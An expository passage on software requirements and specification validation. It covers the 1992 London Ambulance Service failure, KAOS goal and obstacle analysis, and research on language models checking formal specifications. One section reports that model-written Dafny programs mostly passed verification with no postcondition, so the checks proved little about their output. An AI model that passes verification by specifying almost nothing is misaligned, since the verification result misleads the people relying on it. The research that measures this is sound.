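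About half of the safety-related faults (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) were in functions that the software performed incorrectly. In other cases the software lacked a necessary operation, often a check that incoming data were reasonable, or used a wrong value for a limit. All these faults arose mainly because developers had not recognised or understood a requirement. In nearly half of the safety-related errors with this cause, nobody had identified the requirement. The remaining faults were in the interfaces between components and came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams.

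The figure for missing requirements is nearly half of one group of errors, so it doesn't mean that half of all serious faults begin this way. The study covers only two spacecraft and errors that remained until late testing. Coding slips may be easier to catch earlier, which would make requirements errors look more common than they are. But Lutz also found that errors that were not safety-related came more often from the design phase. Late testing found those errors too, so the timing of the tests doesn't easily explain the difference.

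### The London Ambulance Service in 1992

In the early 1990s the London Ambulance Service received 2,000 to 2,500 calls a day and dispatched ambulances using paper forms. A control assistant wrote down the details of a call, a conveyor belt carried the form across the room, and an allocator chose an ambulance. National standards allowed three minutes for these steps and 14 minutes in total before the ambulance arrived. Managers wanted a computer to choose the ambulance in most cases. A tracking system would send it each vehicle's position, and crews would press buttons on a terminal to show whether they were free.

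South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes what happened after the full system went live on the morning of 26 October 1992. Staff coped while there were few calls, but as incidents increased, the computer had correct information about fewer and fewer ambulances. It sent several to the same incident or overlooked the nearest one. The incorrect information generated error messages, which slowed the system and scrolled off the screens before anyone could deal with them. People rang again to ask where their ambulance was, and the average wait for a call to be answered peaked at about ten minutes. The service went back to a partly manual method the next afternoon. The media reported deaths, but no coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance caused one.

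The inquiry team concluded that on those two days the computer system "did what it had been designed to do", and that the design had fatal flaws. This slightly understates the software's faults, since it had 81 known problems outstanding and sometimes failed to propose the nearest ambulance. But the team believed that most of the wrong choices came from wrong or missing information about the vehicles.

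The system failed again on 4 November, this time because of a programming error. The code used a little memory whenever an ambulance was dispatched and never released it, so after three weeks the memory ran out. Verification might have caught this error if the specification had covered memory use, but it would not have revealed that the design needed nearly perfect information.

### Asking, watching and trying things out

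Interviews are the obvious way to find out what people want, but the results depend on who takes part. The ambulance service's requirements document was detailed and precise, but the ambulance crews had little involvement in it. One contract analyst did most of the work, with help from the systems manager. Union representatives were invited, but at first the unions did not want their members to take part. The inquiry team found no evidence that anyone had formally signed off the document.

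People may also leave out habits they take for granted or would rather not mention. Engineers can sometimes discover these habits by watching people work. In London, crews sometimes took a different vehicle from the one the control room had chosen, and ambulance stations were used to making that choice themselves. Someone who spent a few shifts at a station would probably have noticed this. The new system treated each swap as an exception that staff had to correct by hand.

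A prototype, an early and incomplete version of a system, gives people something to react to. The service had planned to introduce the whole system at once, but when it missed its deadline in January 1992, it began using parts separately, which worked much like a prototype. These trials revealed incomplete reports from crews, wrong vehicle positions and crews in unexpected vehicles. This was the missing knowledge about the environment, but the project team did not appreciate what it meant for the design. In October the service still went ahead with a version that made it harder for staff to correct the computer.

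Engineers may also find that people want incompatible things. The managers wanted the nearest available ambulance to go to each incident, whichever station it came from. Crews resented losing their say in the choice of vehicle. They also ended up working further and further from their home station, in unfamiliar areas and with a long drive back at the end of a shift. The two groups wanted different behaviours, so no specification could match both.

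Managers expected the computer to end the old practices, an expectation the inquiry team called "misguided or naive". Crews could still send another vehicle or fail to report what they were doing. Negotiation might have produced a compromise, such as dividing London into areas and normally sending ambulances only within their own area, as the service had done before October 1992. The drawback is that the nearest ambulance may be just across a boundary.

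Van Lamsweerde's distinction between prescriptive and descriptive statements helps in such negotiations. People can bargain over a prescriptive statement, such as "the nearest ambulance should go", but whatever they agree on, the design has to allow for a descriptive one, such as "the radio does not work in some streets".

### Asking why and how

KAOS, a method that van Lamsweerde and others developed, organises requirements around goals. Engineers ask *why* people want something, which leads to a more general goal, and *how* the system could achieve it, which leads to more specific ones. Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), applied the method to the London system. Their most general goal is that every incident gets resolved. One of the goals below it is that, within three minutes of a call, an ambulance that can reach the incident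 within 11 minutes is on its way:

Responded(call) ∧ About(call, inc) ⇒ ◇≤3 min ∃a: Mobilized(a, inc) ∧ •[Available(a) ∧ TimeDist(a, inc) ≤ 11 min]

The symbol ◇≤3 min means "at some time in the next three minutes", and • means "in the previous state". The formula refers to the previous state because an ambulance is presumably no longer available once it has its orders.

Engineers ask how to achieve this goal and get three subgoals: the control room records the incident, an ambulance is allocated to it, and that ambulance sets out. Together the subgoals must entail the original goal, just as E and S must entail R. Engineers keep dividing goals until a single person, device or program can be responsible for each one. The goals assigned to the software go into its specification. Those assigned to people and devices become environment assumptions, because the software can't enforce them.

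Van Lamsweerde calls an assumption about what people ought to do an "expectation", and notes that it may need separate action, such as written procedures. The London system relied on the expectation that crews would press the right buttons in the right order. Much of the training took place so long before the system went live that staff had forgotten some of it.

The structure of goals also records reasons. The 11 minutes in the formula are the 14-minute standard minus three minutes for dispatch. If somebody later allows four minutes for dispatch, they can see from the record that the 11 has to become 10. Without such a record, people may not agree on what has changed. The service had abandoned an earlier dispatch system, funded at about £7.5 million, and was still in arbitration with its suppliers in 1993. A major barrier to a settlement was how much the specification had changed during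 the project.

### Negating the goals

People tend to assume that everything will work when they first draft goals. Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues attribute many missing requirements to this natural inclination in *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness*. In the KAOS method, engineers therefore negate each goal, as van Lamsweerde negated the assumptions about the handbrake, and search for conditions, called obstacles, that would prevent the goal from being met.

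One goal in the London analysis is that an ambulance sent to an incident no more than 11 minutes away arrives within 11 minutes. Van Lamsweerde and Letier look for obstacles to it as follows:

1. They negate the goal: at some time, an ambulance sets out for an incident that is near enough, and 11 minutes later it still has not arrived.
2. They ask what has to remain true on the way if the ambulance is to arrive. It must keep its orders to go to that incident, and its travel time to the incident must keep falling.
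3. They negate each condition. Either the ambulance loses its orders, or it stops or goes in the wrong direction.
4. They look for causes. An ambulance may stop because of a breakdown or traffic, and it may go the wrong way because the crew is lost. The crew may be lost because it is in unfamiliar territory.

The search follows a logical form, but its last step depends on knowing something about ambulance crews. The conditions in step 2 are also necessary but not sufficient for arriving on time. An ambulance that moves slowly but steadily towards the incident and takes 15 minutes violates neither of them. KAOS has a test for such omissions. A list of obstacles is complete if the goal must succeed whenever none of them occurs. The proof relies on people's written statements about the environment, so an incomplete list can pass if one of those statements is false.

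The next table follows a single piece of information, that a crew has accepted its orders, from the ambulance to the dispatch software.

| Goal | Responsible | Possible obstacles | Reported in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew confirms its orders on the terminal | Crew | It forgets, or presses the wrong button | Both missing and wrongly ordered button presses |
| The terminal sends the confirmation | Terminal | It sends nothing, or a different message | – |
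| The confirmation arrives | Radio network | The message is lost or corrupted | Congestion and areas without reception |
| The software records it | Dispatch software | It ignores the message, or records it for the wrong ambulance | Some data not captured |

Engineers can usually deal with an obstacle in several ways. For crews' habit of taking a different vehicle, van Lamsweerde and Letier suggest having the crew tell the radio operator, preventing an ambulance from leaving without orders, or letting crews choose the vehicle officially. They also suggest removing the incident's location from the order printed at the station, so that only the terminal in the chosen ambulance displays it, but they consider this risky if terminals are likely to break down. The best option depends on what managers and crews will accept, so the analysis leads back to negotiation. These choices are easier to make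 before anyone has written the program, because people can still decide which tasks to automate.

Engineers can also weaken a goal, for example by requiring an ambulance to arrive only if it doesn't break down. Patients still need help when it breaks down, so engineers then have to strengthen other goals to ensure that every reported incident gets an ambulance that completes the journey.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier report that their obstacles cover the problems that occurred in 1992. This is weak evidence that the method would have prevented the failure, because they reconstructed the goals from the inquiry report, which already explained what had gone wrong. Their tables list about 35 main obstacles, and eight correspond to something that happened. A project team would have had to judge all 35 without knowing which eight would occur, though the rest were not necessarily false alarms. In a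 second example, a system for scheduling meetings, the method produced all 17 obstacles that Colin Potts had found informally and about a dozen more. This suggests that the method can add to what people find unaided, although its inventors applied it here too.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Engineers need domain knowledge, such as how ambulance crews work, to think of obstacles like these. In *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering*, Araújo, Araújo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 75 papers from leading venues on how such knowledge can support requirements work. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and structure, from tacit knowledge, which consists of experience and expert judgement. They found that 68 papers dealt only with explicit knowledge, two only with tacit knowledge and five with both.

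Most of these papers (69 of 75) mainly proposed a new method, technique or tool. Nearly all included some empirical study, but Araújo and colleagues still see a need for more rigorous evaluation in industry. The papers report practical difficulties, such as missing documentation, unavailable experts, and knowledge that becomes inconsistent as systems and organisations change.

The review covers published research, so it can't show how engineers use domain knowledge in ordinary projects. But it suggests that researchers have concentrated on the easier part of the problem. A tool that extracts knowledge from documents would have found little about crews swapping vehicles if nobody had written about it.

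### Wants that form later

Better interviews can uncover the wishes people already have, but some wishes form only when people see what is possible. In 1982 William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued in *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation* that this is one reason nobody can finish a specification before work on the program begins. In one of their examples, a programmer building a text editor's search command might use an existing search routine that also accepts wildcards, symbols that stand for any text. The specification didn't include wildcards, but people may want them once they know they can have them.

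Building the program can also reveal a limit. Swartout and Balzer give the example of a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first one removed. If the programmer stores it in a fixed-size block of memory, it can hold only so many items. The original specification had no limit, so somebody has to decide whether this one is acceptable, and users may never have considered that question.

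Wants also change after people start using a system. Van Lamsweerde suggests that engineers building an automatic handbrake should ask what drivers will want once they are used to it. In 1980, Meir Lehman argued more generally that a program that automates a human activity becomes part of that activity, so introducing the program changes the situation it was designed for. He called these programs E-programs and distinguished them from programs that solve a problem a formal specification can define completely, such as computing a greatest common divisor. According to his law of continuing change, people have to keep adapting an E-program or it becomes less and less useful. The "law" is a generalisation from the histories of large software systems, and it doesn't predict *what* people will want next.

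The London dispatch system was an E-program. The inquiry team thought that delays and wrong allocations frustrated the crews, who may then have pressed more buttons in the wrong order and swapped vehicles more often. This would have made the computer's information worse and caused more delays. Even careful observation beforehand would have shown an engineer only how the crews behaved under the old system.

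Sometimes people's aims stay the same and engineers learn only later what those aims require. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, write that engineers keep discovering requirements for complicated systems such as spacecraft during and after deployment. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, they studied requirements changes that resulted from unexpected events on seven spacecraft after launch.

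A project can prepare for late discoveries by introducing a system in stages and revising the requirements after each one. The London inquiry team recommended this, and estimated that a complete dispatch system would take up to four years. But each revision creates work for anyone who maintains a formal specification. On the space station project, Easterbrook and Callahan found that developers might revise an English document while analysts were still examining the previous draft. The analysts then had to translate the new draft too, and Easterbrook and Callahan described keeping the two versions consistent as an unsolved problem. Until someone compares the drafts, a proof about the old one may concern a requirement that people have already dropped.

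## Can AI systems check whether a specification matches what a user meant?

Comparing a specification with every new draft of the requirements is slow work for people, and a language model could do much of it. Lahiri argues that such help is becoming essential. Models now write code faster than people can review it, and the tools for verifying code have matured over decades, so validating specifications is now the bottleneck. Because only the user can settle what they meant, Lahiri wants automatic checks to find as many problems as possible and the user to answer questions about the remaining ambiguities.

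A model can usually read the user's request but has no access to the intent behind it. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the request "create a file at /some/path", which doesn't mention the file's owner, contents or permissions. The user probably cares about some of these, so a specification can match the request completely and still allow a file with the wrong permissions.

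### Translating the specification back into English

The simplest check is to show a model the request and the specification and ask whether they match. Amster and colleagues suspect that reading "sort a list" first makes a model too likely to judge that the specification describes sorting. Their tool, claimcheck, uses two models. The first describes the specification in English without access to the request. The second compares that description with the request, without access to the specification itself.

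In one example, the request is to remove the front element of an array, but the contract requires the result to equal a[0..a.Length − 1], which is everything except the last element. The first model's description mentions the last element, and the second model reports the mismatch.

The test of claimcheck used 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. In about a third of the pairs, the specification had been rewritten without changing its meaning, so a model could not score well just by noticing edits. The score averages how often the judge accepts a matching pair and how often it rejects a mismatched one. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, claimcheck scored 88–93%, depending on the language. The same model scored 80–84% when asked directly whether a pair matched, and 83–89% when the question came with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors.

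The tool missed more mismatches when the first model was also given the request, which supports the suspicion about bias. But a stronger judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 91–95% when asked directly. It did about as well with the list as with claimcheck, although Amster and colleagues tried only a slightly weaker version of the tool with this model. Dividing the work may therefore matter less as models improve.

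All the specifications were short, and many of the errors were crude. In two of the four languages, most of the mismatched specifications stated the opposite of the request.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a round trip in which a model turns the English description back into a formula and a solver checks whether it is equivalent to the original. The final comparison is then a proof instead of a model's judgment. However, a round trip can preserve a mistake. The faulty array contract becomes "return everything except the last element" in English and then the same faulty contract again, so the solver confirms that the two are equivalent. The paper therefore treats equivalence as necessary but not sufficient.

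*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) compares the user's request with an English description of the specification, clause by clause and in both directions. The specification is probably too weak if the description leaves out part of the request, and it may be too strong if the description includes something the request doesn't.

### Voting among formalisations

Another approach is to have a model formalise the same request many times. A solver sorts the results into groups of equivalent formulas, and a formula from the largest group is chosen. This works well if the right formula is more common than any single mistake, but models often repeat the same mistake.

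Dai and colleagues found a case where voting among formalisations chose a wrong one. The task was to find the last drop in a list of numbers, or return −1 if the list never drops. Eight of one model's 30 formalisations shared the same mistake, and only five were right. The winning formula is too weak because it accepts −1 for every list. For [6,0,1,2,3], the right answer is 1, the index where the list drops from 6 to 0. A program that searches from the end and stops one position too early returns −1 but would still satisfy the formula.

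Dai and colleagues try to make repeated mistakes less likely by having the model write in two languages built specially for the task:

1. The model writes ten formalisations of the request in an ordinary logical language.
2. An algorithm cuts them into pieces, which become the vocabulary of two new languages. It cuts each formula differently for each language.
3. The model writes ten specifications in each new language.
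4. The tool accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

To express the formula "if p, then q", one language might supply the pieces "if p, then …" and "q", while the other supplies "if …, then …", "p" and "q". The model then has to build the same formula from two pieces in one language and three in the other. Dai and colleagues expect a model to repeat a mistake less often when it has to work out the structure twice. In the list task, the specifications that passed this test allow −1 only when no number is smaller than the one before it.

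They tested the method on two collections of programming tasks, HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench. They used two compact models and ran one of them both with and without extended reasoning, for three model settings in total. In the table, a specification counts as right if it accepted every correct output tested and rejected at least one output from every buggy program. The shares of right specifications are averages over the three settings.

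| Method | Tasks with an accepted specification: HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | Accepted specifications that were right: HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two languages | 30% | 9% | 60% | 57% |
| Round trip | 65% | 52% | 49% | 28% |
| Voting | 73% | 49% | 52% | 43% |

The accepted specifications also caught more bugs. On HumanEval+ they rejected 98.6% of buggy programs, compared with 92.8% for the strongest rival method. On LiveCodeBench they rejected 96.2%, compared with 78.3%. These figures exclude accepted specifications that failed to accept a correct output. About two in five accepted specifications were incorrect, or the solver ran out of time before it could confirm that they were correct.

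The method also gives no answer for most tasks, partly because the models wrote a correct formalisation for only 39% of HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of LiveCodeBench tasks. Voting accepted a specification for 73% and 49% of these tasks respectively, so many of the specifications it accepted must have been wrong. For verification, no answer is usually better than a wrong one, because a programmer can see that a task is unresolved but may not notice a faulty specification.

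There is modest evidence that specifications written in the two different languages are less likely to share mistakes. When two specifications in ordinary logic were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25% of the time on HumanEval+ and 10% on LiveCodeBench. With one specification from each new language, the rates fell to 22% and 6%. Both languages come from the same ten formalisations, and in most cases where the method accepted a wrong specification, none of the ten had been right.

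Disagreement between the languages can also reveal that a request is ambiguous. One HumanEval task asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but the description does not cover the case where the word to look for is empty. For that case, eight of ten specifications in one language required the answer "false", while all ten in the other required "true". The specifications within each language mostly agreed, so the ambiguity became clear only when the two languages were compared. The benchmark's reference program returns "true", but a real user might want either answer, so the next step is to ask them. TiCoder poses questions of this kind.

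### Linking tests to parts of the request

A model can also check a specification against examples instead of against another formula. In *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the model first breaks the request into individual requirements. A request for the most frequent element of a list might yield three: the list is not empty, no element is more frequent than the result, and a specific rule breaks ties. The model then writes tests for each requirement and a specification that gives each requirement its own clause where possible.

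Both numbers in [1,2] occur once, so if the specification accepts the wrong number, it has failed a test of the rule about ties. The model then rewrites only the clause for that rule. Once the specification passes all the tests, the model tries to invent new ones that the specification fails.

Revising specifications using tests linked to requirements raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 59.0% to 86.6% on VERINA, one of the collections of Lean tasks that Feng and colleagues had tested for errors. When the model reviewed and revised its own specifications without tests, it scored 72.2%. A weaker model's score rose from 29.3% to 50.3% with the linked tests, but fell to 27.0% with self-review and to 20.9% with tests that weren't linked to requirements. A weaker model apparently needs each failed test to be linked to the part of the request it concerns.

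The tests need correct answers for comparison, which in this experiment came from a program that a model had written for the same request. If the model misreads the request, the program and the specification may share the mistake, in which case every test will pass. VERINA's own tests, which the model could not see during the process, protect the final score from this error, but a user with a new request has no such tests.

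The choice of tests also affects how many mistakes are found. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) uses problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, including "hacks", which are inputs that contestants wrote to break each other's programs. The hacks exposed faulty specifications that the official tests had missed. Even leading models often failed to write a faithful specification for a problem they could solve in code. Amster and colleagues report that a model acting as judge missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that these tests caught.

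### Programs that are verified against almost nothing

When a model writes both the program and the specification, the easiest way to pass verification is to specify very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They reproduced a 2025 method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a tool translates it into Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they generated ten programs for each of the 164 HumanEval tasks. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs.

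Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, the part of a contract that specifies what the output must be. The verifier had proved other properties of these programs, such as termination, but not that their output was right. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a condition or function defined in a separate specification. That share was 2.7% and 2.3% on two other sets of tasks.

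Vempaty and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in using the verifier's acceptance rate to summarise the quality of the programs, and they warn against blaming the model or the original method. The example in the method's prompt has no postcondition, only a list of expected results that Dafny assumes during verification and checks when the program runs. The model may have copied this pattern.

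They add that their test looks only at names. It rejects a good postcondition, such as "the result is twice the input", if it is written directly into the program. It also accepts a reference to a condition called "MaxCorrect" even if that condition allows any non-negative number, so a program that returns 0 as the maximum of [5,3,7] could pass. For these reasons, the 94.7% is stronger evidence than the 1.9%.

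Vempaty and colleagues' own, stricter method requires every part of a program to pass both the verifier and the test for names before a tool translates it into Rust. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of tasks, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. These failures could come from weak specifications, the translation into Rust, the code that connects the parts or the tests themselves. The researchers do not separate these causes.

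On the second set, 1,316 programs passed both verification and the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues then checked the specifications of these programs by running each postcondition on right and wrong outputs and comparing each condition on inputs with a reference. Only 535 programs, or 41%, passed every check. The rest seemed correct but had a specification that was faulty or at least did not match the reference, which testing only the programs would not have revealed.

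### What the scores measure

All these scores depend on an answer key, which comes from the benchmark's author, a reference program or a rule for introducing errors. The tasks are mostly short and self-contained. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,403 correct and incorrect programs, also based on programming contests. Contest organisers try to state everything a programmer needs to know, which people asking for software usually don't do.

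The reference specifications used for grading can also be wrong. Property-based testing flagged about 11% of those that Feng and Sergey checked in VERINA and CLEVER. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a CLEVER task that asks for the area of a triangle from its base and height. Because of a misplaced condition, the reference specification constrains the answer only when the base is zero. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, it allows an area of 999. A model's specification correctly required 3, but a grader that required equivalence with the reference would have rejected it.

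Some scores also ignore part of the specification. Nair and colleagues wrote a specification that accepted every right output and rejected every wrong one, but treated no input as valid. Any program meets this specification, whatever it does, but a grader that checks only the condition on outputs would give the specification a perfect score. They constructed this case deliberately, so it shows a weakness in the scoring but not how often models make this mistake.

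A high score is therefore reasonable evidence that a model can translate a clear, complete request into a formula. It is much weaker evidence that the formula captures what a particular user wants, because few of these tests involve a user or a request that leaves out something important.

### Larger programs

*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, as well as on single functions. For each problem, the model received a bug report or feature request and the relevant code, and wrote conditions for the functions that needed to change. The researchers then ran the project's tests with these conditions switched on. The conditions had to accept the behaviour of the corrected program and reject that of the faulty one.

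The best model succeeded on 47.0% of the single functions, but the highest score on the project problems was only 20.2%, achieved by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its developer reports that the model could fix 77.2% of those same problems. Writing a correct change was evidently much easier than specifying what it had to do.

The kind of mistake also differed. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are typical of the stronger models.

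| Specifications that … | Single functions | Project problems |
|---|---|---|
| accepted all the right behaviour tested | 88% | 31% |
| rejected all the wrong behaviour tested | 53% | 53% |

The specifications were more often too weak for single functions and more often too strong in larger projects. Many of the failures in larger projects were technical, such as conditions that did not refer correctly to other parts of the code. The 20.2% therefore probably understates how well the models understood the request. The models date from 2025, so current ones would presumably do better.

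There is little other evidence about larger systems. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 30 models on specifying distributed and concurrent systems and found that they could not do so reliably. Models have only a few hundred public TLA+ modules to learn from, compared with millions of programs in common languages.

*AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) comes closer to real users by studying 72 coding sessions in which developers at Meta worked with an AI assistant. For each session, a model wrote an English specification from the conversation and the resulting code. A second model, which saw neither, had to rebuild the code change from the specification. If the rebuilt program behaves differently from the original, the specification has probably left something out.

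In one session, the developer's program cleaned up records from two lists and skipped a customer only if both lists were empty. The developer's summary omitted this rule, and a program rebuilt from the summary stopped as soon as either list was empty. The model's longer specification stated the rule, and a program rebuilt from that specification followed it.

Paltenghi and Chandra could grade 68 rebuilds, and 54% of these passed all three checks: tests from the session, a list of expected behaviours and an overall comparison with the original. After up to three rounds of corrections to the failing specifications, the average score rose from 5.06 to 5.74 out of 6. Models did much of the grading, and the standard was the code the developer had accepted, which may have differed from what the developer wanted. The method also requires finished code.

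The experiment also shows why agreement between models can mislead. Paltenghi and Chandra had the second model rebuild each change three times. Pairs of rebuilds that both passed had an average similarity of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, and pairs that both failed averaged 0.86. Unrelated changes scored about 0.18 on a closely related measure. When a specification omitted something, separate runs tended to fill the gap in the same wrong way, so agreement between rebuilds could not show whether the specification was complete.

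## Which specifications can be checked with little knowledge of users or deployment?

A specifier can check the specification of a sorting program without knowing what its users will sort, because a bank and a library want the same thing from such a program. Galois' essay *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that few systems are like this.

### A compiler and a web browser

The essay imagines two orders for verified software. The first is for a formally verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler (a program that translates source code into processor instructions). Filling this order would be absurdly expensive, but engineers know how to do it because they have already built a verified compiler. The second order is for a verified web browser, which nobody can start building because nobody can say formally what a browser is.

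Galois lists five characteristics that the most useful formal specifications often have:

- The specifier can write it with fairly simple mathematical notions.
- People or tools can use it to reason about the system.
- It describes what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything outside.
- Designers and users agree that the system should match it.
- It changes little when the system changes.

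The first two mainly help with comprehensibility. The other three reduce how much a specifier has to learn about the world. A clear boundary, for example, lets the specifier judge an output without investigating where it will be used.

A compiler does well on all five. Programmers want very different things from their programs, but they all want the compiled program to behave as the source code prescribes. No comparable sentence describes what people want from a browser, which has to infer how a badly written page should look and whose users judge much of the result by eye.

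Galois' clients usually have systems of the second kind. When Galois asks them for a specification, they produce two slides or a 7,000-page document. If the system contradicts the document, they say that it doesn't matter, or that they changed that part six months ago. Writing a specification together goes no better. The client has never thought about the case in question, or about the second case that follows from it, and wants to know how long this will take. These dialogues are caricatures, but they describe people who haven't settled what they want, like someone who has never considered whether common elements should appear twice. Galois adds that designers and engineers typically don't need the complete view that a formal specification requires.

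### The search for a formal PDF

The PDF document format should be a favourable case because it has a well-maintained standard, many example files and many programs that read it. The company Galois spent several years formalising the format with the PDF Association, which develops the standard, and built a new language, DaeDaLus, for the work. This was part of SafeDocs, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA.

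When a PDF doesn't open, people blame the PDF reader, not the program that created the file. Every reader therefore tries to repair faulty files, and each does it slightly differently, so two readers may interpret the same file differently. In a large collection, Galois could identify some files that followed the standard closely and some that an attacker had built to exploit a weakness, but nobody could say whether the majority were good or bad. A specification that admits only files that follow the standard closely is too strong for people who want their old files to open. One that admits any file that some reader can open may be too weak, because it also admits the attacker's files. The finished specification didn't describe what real readers do or define what they should do.

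Galois goes a little too far in concluding that PDF does not exist as a category that anyone could formalise. An archive could write a precise specification of the files it accepts and refuse the rest. But the project could not find a specification that suited everybody who has to open a PDF, and to choose a narrower one, the specifier would need to know who the PDF reader is for.

### Sorting, compilers and cryptographic routines

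Sorting is easy to validate because its specification concerns only the input list, the output list and an order, and anyone can judge a short example. The specification still assumes that the program calling the routine supplies the order people want. Swedish dictionaries put "ä" after "z", while German ones usually treat it like "a", so a routine can sort correctly by the German rule and still put Swedish customers' names in the wrong place. The order must also be consistent. If it puts a before b, b before c and c before a, the three can't be sorted.

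A compiler can be checked against the source program, so the specifier doesn't need to know what that program is for. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) outlines how the developers of CompCert, a verified C compiler, proved that each construct of the language translates correctly, then extended the result to whole programs by induction on their structure. The proof still assumes that the formal definitions of the source and target languages are right and that the processor follows its definition. Such specifications also usually omit running time, so a compiler that meets them can introduce a timing difference that leaks a secret.

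Timing matters most for cryptographic routines, which are otherwise among the easiest programs to specify. A published standard fixes the output for every input, and two computers can exchange encrypted messages only if both follow it, so the correct output doesn't depend on users' preferences. But an attacker may learn the key by measuring how long the routine takes, and a caller may misuse the routine, as Wi-Fi devices did when the KRACK attack made them reuse packet numbers.

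Users also assume that the algorithm itself is secure. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on the HAWK signature scheme and an improved attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher, both from its model Claude Mythos. Green (2026) discusses them in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*. A program can compute HAWK signatures exactly as specified and still protect its users less than they expect.

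Even a standard component can require more decisions than these. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove anything about it, someone has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the queue may run out of memory, and which operations must happen in a single step. The right answers presumably depend on the programs that will use the queue.

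### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Some properties are worth proving for almost any program. One is memory safety, which rules out errors such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Nobody needs such an error for a legitimate purpose, so a specifier can require memory safety without knowing what the program is for. The same detector can look for memory errors in a mail server and in a game. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) contrasts memory errors with logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Logic bugs rarely trigger a failure that an automated tool can detect.

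In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that works on formal methods, published the largest example so far of proving properties of this general kind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on proofs about 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests such software continuously. A fuzz test is a small program that passes a great variety of inputs to a library and watches for failures. The researchers took specifications from these tests in the following way:

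1. An existing fuzz test expects the library to handle each input it tries without failing.
2. The researchers restated this expectation as a property of the compiled program: for every input under 64 MB, it exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. (An assertion is a condition that a programmer has written into the code.)
3. Claude wrote a proof, and the proof assistant Rocq checked it.

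There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so testing could not replace the proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work covered 239 fuzz tests and took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the XML library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a block of memory.

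The specifications took so little effort to write because somebody had already decided what to test. They are also very weak. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would never crash, so it would satisfy the general part of the property. Only the assertions can express what a particular library is for, and writing them took a programmer who knew the library.

The published limits are mostly assumptions about the environment. The model covers a single-threaded program with all its code in one file and a fixed amount of memory, running on a RISC-V processor under Linux. EconoTimes notes that the guarantee applies only to the chosen entry points and does not rule out other bugs. Another program might call the same library's functions in an order that no fuzz test uses.

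Working on compiled programs removed a large assumption, that the compiler is correct, though people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux (Keles, 2026, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*). This helps because errors do occur underneath verified code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that fuzzing a verified implementation of the compression library zlib exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code the program ran on.

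The same project also proved two stronger results, both for programs whose correct behavior other people had already settled. One showed that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, the published definition of the format. The other concerned a new interpreter for part of the Python language, with the existing interpreter, CPython, as the oracle. OpenNET reports that the two interpreters gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The remaining 0.05%, roughly 850 programs, were known edge cases.

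### What seL4's proofs assume

Galois also counts microkernels among naturally formalisable systems. The seL4 microkernel's *What the Proofs Assume* states the assumptions behind its proofs. The table lists most of them and who is best placed to check each one.

| Assumption | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of Arm assembly code are correct, including those that manage the caches | Kernel programmers |
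| About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a consistent starting state | Kernel programmers |
| The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it | Its manufacturer and its owner |
| Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or do not overwrite the kernel | Whoever builds the product |
| The hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak | Nobody, since the developers know it is false |

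The last assumption applies only to the proof that secrets stay confidential. That proof covers information stored inside the kernel but not timing, so its conclusion holds only for the channels in the model.

None of this requires interviewing the people who will use a device that runs seL4. But the fourth assumption depends on deployment. If a product contains a device with direct access to memory, someone has to verify its driver. seL4's security proofs also assume a correctly configured system, according to a list of known caveats.

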